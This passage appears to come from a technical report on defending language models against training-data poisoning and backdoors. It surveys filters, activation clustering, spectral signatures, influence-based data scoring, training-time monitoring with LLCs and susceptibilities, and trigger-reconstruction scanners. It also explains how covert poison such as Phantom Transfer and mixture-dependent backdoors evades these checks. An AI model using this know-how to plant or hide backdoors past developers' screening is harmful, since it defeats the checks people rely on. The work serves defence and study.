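Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text, so it catches only repeated poison. It made no difference in the simulation of planted comments. In the bracket experiment it would have halved the poison, because Wang and Murfet used each added string twice. However, they could have generated more strings instead of reusing them.

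Filters removed far more of the planted comments. Of the pages carrying them, 28.8% passed the rules on length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality filter, which gives the 5.5% survival rate mentioned earlier. Only 7.2% of pages survived even with their original, harmless comments, so the filters were mostly rejecting poor pages, whether or not they contained poison.

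A perplexity filter removes text that a trusted language model finds improbable. It should catch the random gibberish in the 250-document attack, and probably the garbled stories in *Infusion*, but it would let fluent poisoned text through.

Rewriting documents also removes some kinds of poison more reliably than others. Some developers use a language model to paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested how often different kinds of poison survive this. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, whereas claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger strings attached to them survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting might therefore break a backdoor without removing the attacker's content.

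More sophisticated content checks also struggle to detect poison that reads like ordinary training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, all in the style of a mathematics dataset. The researchers tried three anomaly detectors, each set to flag 2% of the examples, on the questions, the answers and both together. They also asked a language model to judge each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Most of these configurations caught none of the poisoned examples.

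A simple filter could still catch a mechanism-targeted poison, even if it wasn't designed to. When Chen and colleagues looked for the samples that most promoted induction heads, they found highly repetitive text, including XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings. Ordinary rules against repetition would remove some of this text. The invoice company might likewise stop a careless fraudster by rejecting scans with illegible supplier names.

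The bracket poison would be harder to filter, since every added string was valid and correctly labeled. However, "almost nested" strings were unusually common, making up at least 18% of the modified dataset compared with about 0.5% of random strings. A defender could notice this by comparing the data with a trusted sample, provided they thought to count that type of string.

### Why false alarms matter

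The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, of which an attacker might need to poison only 250. The table compares this case with the invoice company's, assuming in both that a filter catches every poisoned item and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Pretraining | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
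| Items in the dataset | 260 million | 40,000 |
| Poisoned items | 250 | 300 |
| Clean items flagged | 2.6 million | 397 |
| Share of flagged items that are poisoned | 0.01% | 43% |

The invoice company could check its 697 flagged invoices by hand. At a minute per document, the language-model developer would need about 43,000 hours to check its flagged documents, or more than 20 years of full-time work by one person. Only about one in 10,400 of those documents would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million.

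The developer could simply delete everything the filter flagged. Losing 1% of the data is probably acceptable, so filtering can be useful even when the base rate of poison is low. Its usefulness then depends mainly on how much poison gets through. If a filter catches 90%, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the dataset has to plant 2,500. But the developer wouldn't learn whether anyone had attacked them. A filter that removes one kind of clean document more often than others also changes the proportions in the data, which might create the sort of gap that a mechanism-targeted attack needs.

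### Looking for clusters in activations

In 2018, researchers proposed two methods that examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Both require a model trained on the suspect data, so developers must train on that data once before they can screen it for the final training run.

Activation clustering records a model's late-layer activations for all the examples with one label, then uses those activations to divide the examples into two groups. If an attacker has given that label to images with a trigger, the model probably classifies those images by the trigger and the others by their real content. The poisoned images should then form a separate, smaller group.

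Spectral signatures look for the direction, v, along which the activations for one label vary most. Each example gets the score

s = [(a − ā) · v]²

where a is the example's activation and ā is the average for that label. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poison is both distinctive and common enough to influence v. Suppose a share ε of the examples lies at a distance D from the rest along some direction. The poison adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. If the clean examples have a variance of 1 and D is 10, a 2% share of poison adds about 2, which would be easy to see. A share of 250 in 260 million adds about 0.0001.

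Both methods assume that the model handles poisoned and clean examples differently, which may not be true when the poison targets the model's mechanisms. If the fraudster succeeds, the classifier applies the order-number rule to honest invoices too, so there may be no separate group to find. The fraudster's invoices could still form a cluster because they share a layout, but so would any other supplier's.

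### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods in *Phantom Transfer* on a poison with almost no visible trace. Their attacker tampers with a fine-tuning dataset to make a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. The examples look like ordinary requests with short answers. The researchers measure success by asking the model for its favourite person, country or religion, depending on the target, in 50 different wordings and counting how often it names the target.

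The attack worked in nearly every combination of four fine-tuned models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B) and four targets. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. On three other models, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 96%.

The eleven data-level defences include a control that removes a random 10% of the examples. The word-frequency filter and the language-model judge each come in two versions. In the "oracle" version, the defender knows the target and the attack method. Paraphrasing has another model rewrite every answer. Four methods look for unusual examples in text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. The last defence is a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. The table gives the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini after each defence.

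| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, oracle | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
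| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE (a later variant of spectral signatures) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest (a general outlier detector) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be noise. Paraphrasing considerably reduced three of the four attacks, and the classifier stopped one, but no defence stopped the attack for every target.

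The detection rates are more discouraging than the table. The word-frequency filters and judges caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. On clean data, the basic word-frequency filter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge 7.8%, so both did about as well as random removal. The same two filters caught every example of an older backdoor with an odd trigger word, but this poison didn't leave the trace they needed.

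However, the test was unfair to some defences. In the main experiments every example was poisoned, so clustering and outlier methods had no clean majority to compare with. These methods also used embeddings from a separate, general-purpose model instead of activations from a model trained on the poison. Draganov and colleagues did test a backdoored version in which half the data was clean, and the attack survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing, but they didn't formally test human reviewers.

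*Phantom Transfer* describes output-targeted poisoning, because the attacker wants a particular answer. It is still relevant here because the data never openly demonstrates the attacker's goal, as would also be the case in a mechanism-targeted attack. Each example apparently contributes a little, so a filter that judges examples one at a time has almost nothing to detect.

### Poison that works only in a mixture

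A developer might screen a new dataset by training a small model on it and testing the result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case in which this test fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. The poisoned lists came from a copy of the model that tended to reply in German, and their prompts contained a particular name, which served as the trigger. The clean lists came from the ordinary model and lacked the trigger. No German appeared in any list, but models can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the trait doesn't appear in it, an effect known as subliminal learning.

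| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Replies in German when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | At most 4.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 58.7% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0% |

Without the trigger, the models kept replying in English. Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German.

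Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the number task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can associate German with either. Let t be the strength of the association with the task and m the association with the trigger. Training on n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples then amounts to minimising

n_p(1 − t − m)² + (a + n_c)t² + cm²

The first term is small when the two associations together account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so they push t towards zero. The constants a and c represent how hard each association is to change. The task takes up most of the prompt and the trigger is only a name, so a is much smaller than c.

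At the minimum, (a + n_c)t = cm, which gives

m = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)]

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, m is about 0.03, because nearly all of the association is with the number task. Ordinary conversations don't contain that task, so the trait doesn't show in them. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises m to about 0.76, because the clean data rules out the task as an explanation and leaves only the trigger.

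As with the two invoice rules, the poisoned data fits two explanations, and other data determines which one the model learns. Here the attack worked because of other data that came from an honest source.

The formula also predicts that unrelated clean data won't help the attack, and the experimental results mostly match. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German replies disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on the source of the responses to the instructions. A developer's normal training mixture could easily contain enough similar data for the effect to occur.

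Adding other training data can also strengthen an unwanted behaviour outside subliminal learning. After training on data that included 500 mislabelled digits with a small patch in the corner, an image classifier gave the wrong label to 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 clean digits of the mislabelled kinds raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding 9,000 other clean digits lowered it to 6.2%. In another experiment, a model was trained only on examples of cheating at tasks, with a prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When these examples made up 20% of the training data, the rate was 15.7%.

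This finding doesn't fully generalise. The regression doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had enough poisoned examples. When poisoned examples were very rare, more clean data weakened the effect again. Clarke and colleagues used small models and didn't test pretraining. They suggest removing features that identify a dataset's source, such as templates or tags, before mixing datasets, but they haven't tested this.

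A developer can't certify a contractor's dataset as safe by testing the dataset on its own. The developer has to test the final training mixture, in its final proportions, and even that testing may miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger.

### Scoring documents by their effect on the model

To catch poison aimed at a model's internal mechanisms, a developer would have to determine how each document would change them. The nearest existing methods do this for broad character traits. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy, and used them to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model those traits.

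Their score, called Projection Difference, compares the answer in the training data, y, with the answer the model would have given anyway, y′:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector and a(x, y) is the activation when the model processes prompt x with answer y. A high score means the training answer has more of the trait than the model's own answer. A simpler version, Vector Filter, uses only v · a(x, y), so the model doesn't have to generate an answer.

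Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combined this idea with influence functions. Their version targets the model's activation along v instead of a particular output, which is the usual target. They compared all four methods on datasets that were half benign and half harmful, with the harmful half containing bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. For each method, they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model.

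All four methods could reduce the unwanted trait. For malice in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on every dataset. The faster methods did well when the harmful data resembled the trait, as with bad medical advice, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. Wrong sums don't look malicious, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse. Mechanism-targeted poison probably wouldn't resemble the harm it causes either, so screening for it may require the slower methods.

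| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for 260 million at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 172 days |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 427 days |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 9.6 years |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds | 9.6 years |

A developer could divide this work among many machines. The figures for the two slower methods leave out the initial calculation of the inverse Hessian.

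Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, did best on real post-training data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on a public collection of conversations, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. This result is encouraging for removing ordinary harmful content, but nobody had tried to hide anything in that dataset.

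Methods that score how strongly a text expresses a trait may not catch the poison described in *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov and colleagues found that text openly expressing the target sentiment often transferred it less well than their covert poison, so these methods could give the most effective examples low scores.

Kowal and colleagues also used their method to find backdoor data in a model with 33 million parameters, without knowing the trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after poisoning, then looked for the training examples that activated the new features. The method ranked the poisoned examples well above the clean ones, with an average precision of about 0.95 (1 would be perfect). But the poisoned examples openly showed the bad behaviour, and the method needs a model that has already trained on them.

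### Applying this to mechanisms

Kowal and colleagues mention that their method could be extended to circuits. Chen and colleagues had already published something similar in January 2026. They use an influence function, restricted to one attention head's parameters, to score each training sample by its estimated effect on how well that head does its job. They confirmed by retraining that the scores find samples that matter, but they didn't test the method as a screen for poison.

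Some of their results suggest such a screen could be practical. The same samples tended to matter for different induction heads, so a defender might not need to score every head separately. Synthetic data based on patterns found with a 14-million-parameter model also strengthened induction heads in a 160-million-parameter model, so a small model might be able to screen data for a larger one.

The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, but induction heads continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the samples during part of training. Deleting the highest-scoring documents may therefore do little to prevent a structure from forming if many others support it. Deletion might work better against a planted mechanism that has less support in the clean data, though no one has tested this.

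The main obstacle is that the defender has to choose which structure to look for. Patterning and these scores both need a model in which the structure already exists. The invoice company could train one small classifier on each rule and check which invoices favour the order-number rule, much as Wang and Murfet did with brackets. A language-model developer can't do this for every mechanism an attacker might want.

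Scoring documents individually would also miss poison spread across many weak examples. Suppose the scores of clean documents average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning raises a document's score by 0.1. A threshold that flags 1% of clean documents would catch only 1.3% of the poisoned ones. But the average score of 10,000 independent documents has a standard error of 0.01, so if all of them came from one poisoned source, their average would be ten standard errors too high. With 250 documents, the difference would be only 1.6 standard errors, and many clean sources would differ by that much by chance if thousands were checked.

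Provenance would help most here, because the defender needs to know which documents to average. Honest sources also differ from one another (an archive of LaTeX files would favour induction heads, for example), so the defender should compare each source with similar ones. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison across many accounts. Adding up small effects in this way is only a proposal, with no published test against mechanism-targeted poison.

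The scores would also have to apply to the whole mixture. A susceptibility describes the response of a model trained on a particular distribution, so a score calculated for one dataset may change when the developer adds another. *Homeopathic Learning* shows how large that change can be. Testing every combination of 20 sources would take about a million training runs, so a developer could test only the planned mixture and perhaps a few versions with one source left out.

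It would be much easier for the invoice company to look for missing data. If it counted its invoices by whether the supplier is registered and whether there is an order number, it would find two of the four combinations empty and could add examples of both before training. It wouldn't have to identify any poisoned invoices, but someone would have to think of the order-number rule.

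## Watching internal structure form during training

Screening can miss poison made of genuine, correctly labelled examples, but the developer has another chance to notice it while the model trains. Developers usually save checkpoints during a long run, and they can measure internal structures at each one and compare the results with a reference run on data they trust. This is still only a proposal, and a search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published study that used LLCs or susceptibilities to detect poisoning during training. The evidence for it comes from studies in which researchers observed ordinary training or changed the data themselves.

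The closest precedent is *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which tracks the loss on individual examples and reports that models learn backdoored examples faster than clean ones. The defender sets aside examples with unusually low loss early in training, then trains the model to unlearn the connection between the trigger and the planted response. Poison aimed at a mechanism may not stand out this way. In the invoice case, the order-number rule works just as well on honest invoices, so the loss on those would fall too.

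### Why a checkpoint can show more than the finished model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC of a 3-million-parameter language model throughout training. They divided training into stages at the plateaus in the LLC curve, then looked for what changed in each stage. Wang and Murfet later used the same model for their induction experiment.

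| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned common pairs of tokens |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned longer common sequences and began to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to exchange information in the second stage, before the model's outputs or the heads' attention patterns measurably changed. Internal measurements might therefore give a defender some warning before the model's behaviour changes.

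Sometimes the only trace may be a change in when a structure forms. Chen and colleagues, for example, sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads without much changing their final strength. A change that disappears by the end of training probably does no harm, but it would still give the defender evidence that something about the data was different.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a model of about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear function from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with unusually large values, and its LLC fell sharply. Tests on typical inputs alone would have shown only the improvement. Nobody had poisoned this model, but a mechanism-targeted attack would aim for a similar result.

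### What each measurement has detected

The LLC summarises the whole model in one number, so a defender can track it without guessing which structure will form. It has also been informative outside language modelling. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that, in a simple grid environment, sudden rises in the LLC accompanied sudden drops in regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward. But a change in the LLC doesn't identify the structure responsible. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large developments to produce visible plateaus, and a circuit that recognised one company's name would probably be too small to produce one.

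Susceptibilities of individual components are more specific. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how the same small model's 16 heads responded to different kinds of token during training. The response to repeated pairs was small until about step 2,000, then grew slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when it began to grow faster. Among the tokens that complete repeated pairs, the share of variance along the induction mode rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500.

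Whether a change is visible can depend on which component is measured. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a transformer trained to simulate colliding particles. The researchers measured its response to data with stronger collisions. When they restricted the measurement to attention heads, the response changed sign just as the model learned to handle collisions, while the same measurement on the whole model stayed flat.

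Both of these measurements require someone to choose a pattern in advance, but grouping tokens by their susceptibilities does not. Wang, Baker and colleagues found the spacing fin this way without looking for it. The fin was clear on their map of the tokens' responses but disappeared when they plotted only the first three principal components (the directions in which the responses vary most). A defender who tracked only those components would have missed it.

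Gordon and colleagues found their 510 clusters in Pythia-14M by linking each token to the tokens with the most similar responses, then looking for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. The clusters separate asterisks that mean multiplication from asterisks that mark formatting, and group "will", "must", "should" and "would" together. Such clusters could help a defender, because a planted mechanism might make the model treat a familiar token in an unfamiliar way. However, Gordon and colleagues clustered finished models and did not follow the clusters through training.

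Rare patterns are also hard to find this way. A pattern that occurs once in every 100,000 tokens would appear about eight times in a sample of 780,000. One of the smaller clusters that Gordon and colleagues show, for dashes used as separators, contains 60 tokens. If an attacker's trigger never occurs in the measured text, no cluster can form around it.

Circuit-specific scores, such as the prefix-matching score for induction heads, are the most direct measurements, but they exist only for circuits that researchers already understand.

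### What the patterning runs would have shown a defender

Wang and Murfet's induction experiment shows what these measurements look like after the data has been changed. They reported scores for individual heads, the loss on the original text, and the share of variance explained by the induction mode, which is the second principal component of the response matrix. The variance and loss results come from one run per setting.

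| Weight on tokens that complete repeated pairs | Variance explained at the end of training | Induction heads | Loss on the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 2.96% | Usually one | Lowest |
| 0 | 0.98% | Almost none | Highest, separating from the normal run around when the circuit usually forms |
| 2 | 2.88% | Formed earlier, with higher scores | Above normal, separating at about the same time |
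| 4 | 2.16% | Formed earlier, often three | Above normal, separating sooner |

Suppression is obvious in every column. Amplification is much harder to see in the variance, which fell when the tokens counted four times as much. The share of variance depends on everything else the heads respond to, so a stronger circuit doesn't necessarily raise it. The figure of 2.16% is close to the 2.24% that Wang and Murfet report for the original model, which trained on unmodified data for 50,000 steps instead of about 20,000.

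The effect was clearer during training. In both amplified settings, the heads' response to repeated pairs rose noticeably sooner than normal, although it ended only slightly higher. A defender would probably have missed the fourfold amplification by checking only the variance in the finished model, but would have had a good chance of noticing it by measuring the heads' response at several checkpoints.

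An outsider's intervention would probably be weaker and harder to notice, and the defender in this story already knows to look at induction.

### A monitoring procedure

The defender first chooses what to measure. The list should include any mechanism an attacker would plausibly want, some ordinary circuits for comparison, and at least one measurement that doesn't assume a particular structure, such as the LLC or clusters. The invoice company can name its two competing rules, so at every checkpoint it can test the classifier on an invoice that has an order number but comes from an unregistered supplier. Measuring extra patterns takes fairly little compute because the same samples can be reused for many of them, but a language-model developer may still leave the attacker's mechanism off the list.

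The spacing fin is only partly reassuring, because spacing tokens made up about 16% of the text that Wang, Baker and colleagues measured. An unexplained change is also possible. Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant in the last 33,000 steps of their language model's training, but the later maps show the spacing fin joining another group of tokens during that period.

The developer then does the reference runs, which should use the same architecture and settings as the suspect run, with several random seeds. For a large model, the developer would have to train small models on both the trusted data and the suspect data instead, and compare those. Comparing a small reference model directly with the full-sized model would be unreliable. Gordon and colleagues found that clusters from Pythia-14M remained recognisable in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the same search found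 only 241 to 358 clusters in the larger models. Training only small models would miss any mechanism that forms only in a large model.

The comparison also depends on the trusted data. If that data contains the same poison, the training runs will match despite the poisoning. Harmless differences in the data may also make the runs differ. For instance, a dataset with more computer code has more long sequences of spaces, which could change the spacing fin without any attacker.

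Wang and Murfet calculate that mapping one checkpoint of their small language model takes about 40 million forward passes, nearly three times as many as training the model. Mapping 20 checkpoints in each of six runs would therefore take about 320 times as much computation as training one model. The ratio would probably be lower for larger models.

The defender then sets thresholds from the variation between reference runs. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a clean run should fall within this range 95% of the time:

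m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of reference runs, m is their average, and s is their standard deviation. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and is large when k is small, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the usual variation.

The normal patterning run and the original model can serve as two reference runs, although they differ in length. Their values, 2.96% and 2.24%, average 2.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.51 points. With only two runs, the range extends 7.9 points either side of the average, which is too wide to be useful. If further runs had the same average and spread, four runs would give a range of 0.79% to 4.41%, which still includes the suppressed run at 0.98%, and five would give 1.05% to 4.15%, which excludes it. The run with fourfold amplification, at 2.16%, would fall within the range however many reference runs the defender trained.

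A separate threshold for every measurement would also produce too many false alarms. Sixteen heads, eight kinds of token and 20 checkpoints give 2,560 measurements, so thresholds that each flag 5% of clean results would flag an average of 128 in a clean run. A simpler rule is to take the suspect run and 19 reference runs, find each run's largest deviation from the other 19, and flag the suspect run if its deviation is the largest. A clean suspect run that is otherwise comparable to the reference runs has a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged.

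The sampler's settings must be the same throughout. For the original language model, *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that the second component explained 2.62% of the variance. Wang and Murfet later measured 2.24%, using smaller steps and more draws. The difference is nearly as large as the standard deviation in the example above. The researchers who studied colliding particles say they did not systematically test how much their results depend on the sampler.

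To compare checkpoints, the defender needs to save them at useful times. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, saving a checkpoint every 5,000 steps would miss the first and third stages of development. Saving checkpoints more often early in training helps, because much of the development happens then.

Comparing when a structure appears and how strong it becomes is also better than comparing raw values at a fixed step. Suppose a score normally rises from 0.1 to 0.7 between steps 10,000 and 12,000. A run that is 1,000 steps late will be 0.3 lower at step 11,000, even if it is otherwise identical. Wang, Baker and colleagues found that the stage boundaries moved slightly between their four seeds. The spacing fin also formed differently, first separating from the other tokens in two seeds but not in the other two.

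A defender also can't compare runs by matching heads in the same position, because the induction heads were the seventh and eighth heads of the second layer in one seed but the first head of that layer in another. The defender has to match heads by what they do. Even then, runs may be hard to compare, as Truong found when trying to match checkpoints between them.

Finally, the defender investigates any deviation by repeating the measurement and then working out which kinds of text are responsible. Wang and Murfet did something similar after retraining a model on data in which long runs of spaces had been collapsed. The retrained model had a slightly higher loss than the original model on the original text, but nearly the same loss on the collapsed text, so the difference apparently came from the runs of spaces.

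If a data source looks suspicious, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the deviation and continue training twice, once with the source and once without it. If the deviation appears only with the source, the source is causing it, although the contributor may be honest. If it appears in both runs, the cause could be another source, the random seed, or a structure that had begun to form before the checkpoint.

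### Evidence from models with billions of parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) conducted the most detailed study at this scale, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They examined 144 components of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, at all 154 of its public checkpoints. By changing or switching off components, they had already identified 26 that help the model close nested brackets. They then asked whether measurements of the loss around a component changed when that component became more or less important to the task.

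The Fisher trace measures how strongly a model's predictions change on average when a component's parameters move slightly. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of switching that component off. Replacing the component's own effect with the median effect across all components only lowered the correlation to 0.50. Most of the signal was therefore a trend shared by the whole model, which a monitoring system would have to subtract before it could identify one unusual component.

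Ji and colleagues also used a version of the LLC estimate that counts the directions in which the data constrains a component. This count was more specific to each component. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. They attribute the low correlation to established circuit components growing stronger along directions that are already constrained. A defender using this count could therefore miss an attack that strengthens an existing circuit instead of creating a new one. A third measurement, how much the predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down slightly, avoids this problem. Its correlation with importance was 0.97.

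Measuring components one at a time can also mislead. The eight heads in the first layer partly substitute for one another, so switching off all eight does far more damage than the effects of switching off each one alone would suggest. The sum of their individual Fisher traces tracked the sum of those separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of switching off all eight together (0.03). Measuring heads individually could therefore miss a planted mechanism spread across several interchangeable heads.

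The standard sampler was unreliable in this model. It moved each parameter by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so the results no longer described the model under study. Pulling the parameters back more strongly made the estimate reflect only the prior. Ji and colleagues had to restrict their samples to settings that preserved the predictions.

They cite other LLC and susceptibility measurements in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues measured susceptibilities in their 9-billion-parameter reward model. These measurements show that the calculations are possible in models of that size, but not that someone could recognise a planted mechanism from the results.

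LLC estimates also appear less reliable on ordinary text. At the final checkpoint of Pythia-1B, ranking components by LLC estimate and ranking them by the effect of switching them off gave a correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings. The correlation was only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. A developer monitoring pretraining would mostly be measuring natural text, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

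## Inspecting a finished model for planted mechanisms

Inspecting the finished model may be the only check available to someone who downloaded it or paid a contractor to train it. Nearly all the published methods look for backdoors, and each one assumes that a backdoor has a particular feature, such as a short trigger or an unusual pattern in the parameters. Those assumptions often fail when the attacker has targeted a mechanism, so a defender also needs to compare the model with clean ones and test it on inputs unlike the training data.

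### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, was an early and influential method for finding triggers in image classifiers. It assumes that a small patch of pixels makes the classifier give one label to any image. Making a clean model call every image a cat takes large changes to the images, but if an attacker has planted a trigger for "cat", a few pixels are enough. The method has three steps:

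1. For each label, search for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to a whole set of clean images.
2. Compare the sizes of the patches.
3. Flag the model if one label's patch is much smaller than the others.

The search minimises

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mΔ), t) + c|m|

over a set of clean images x. Here f is the classifier, t is the label and Δ is the pattern. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and controls where the pattern replaces the image. The last term penalises large masks.

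Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes of 9, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55, 56, 58, 60 and 62. The median is 54.5, and the median distance from it is 4. Multiplying by the standard factor of 1.4826 gives a typical spread of 5.9. The smallest mask is 45.5 below the median, or 7.7 times this spread. Neural Cleanse's threshold is 2, so it flags that mask's label.

This approach doesn't transfer easily to language models. A classifier with ten labels needs ten searches, but a language model can produce any text. Its triggers are also sequences of tokens, which a search can't adjust gradually the way it adjusts pixels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

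Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poison. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and sample its output under 510 different generation settings. The output often contains fragments of training data.
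2. Group similar outputs together and extract the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how much it acts like a trigger.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable it is. D is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger should make all three terms low, because the prompt's tokens attend little to it, the output becomes predictable, and the normal answer becomes unlikely.

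The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

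The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Two other methods did worse on the same kinds of model. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, detected 77% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83% for the scanner. ICLScan, which requires the defender to know the planted behaviour, detected 42%.

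Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

The search for candidates doesn't require knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final check partly does. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and a code-security tool for insecure code, so a defender would need a suitable measure for each kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning. A model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens might not reproduce those documents as readily.

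Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model and found only one related to the backdoor. They used one generation setting instead of the scanner's 510, so they tested the idea behind the scanner but not the full procedure.

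Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the planted behaviour and had to find only the trigger. They could work out the trigger's meaning in toy models but not in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

A defender may also learn that a model is poisoned without learning how. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a benchmark in which some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A flag is enough to reject a downloaded model, but it is less useful to a developer who has spent months training a model and needs to know what to repair.

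### Classifying models from their weights

Weight classifiers assume that poisoning leaves a statistical trace in the model's parameters, also called its weights. The defender doesn't have to run the model on any input. A typical method has four steps:

1. Train many clean and backdoored models with the same architecture.
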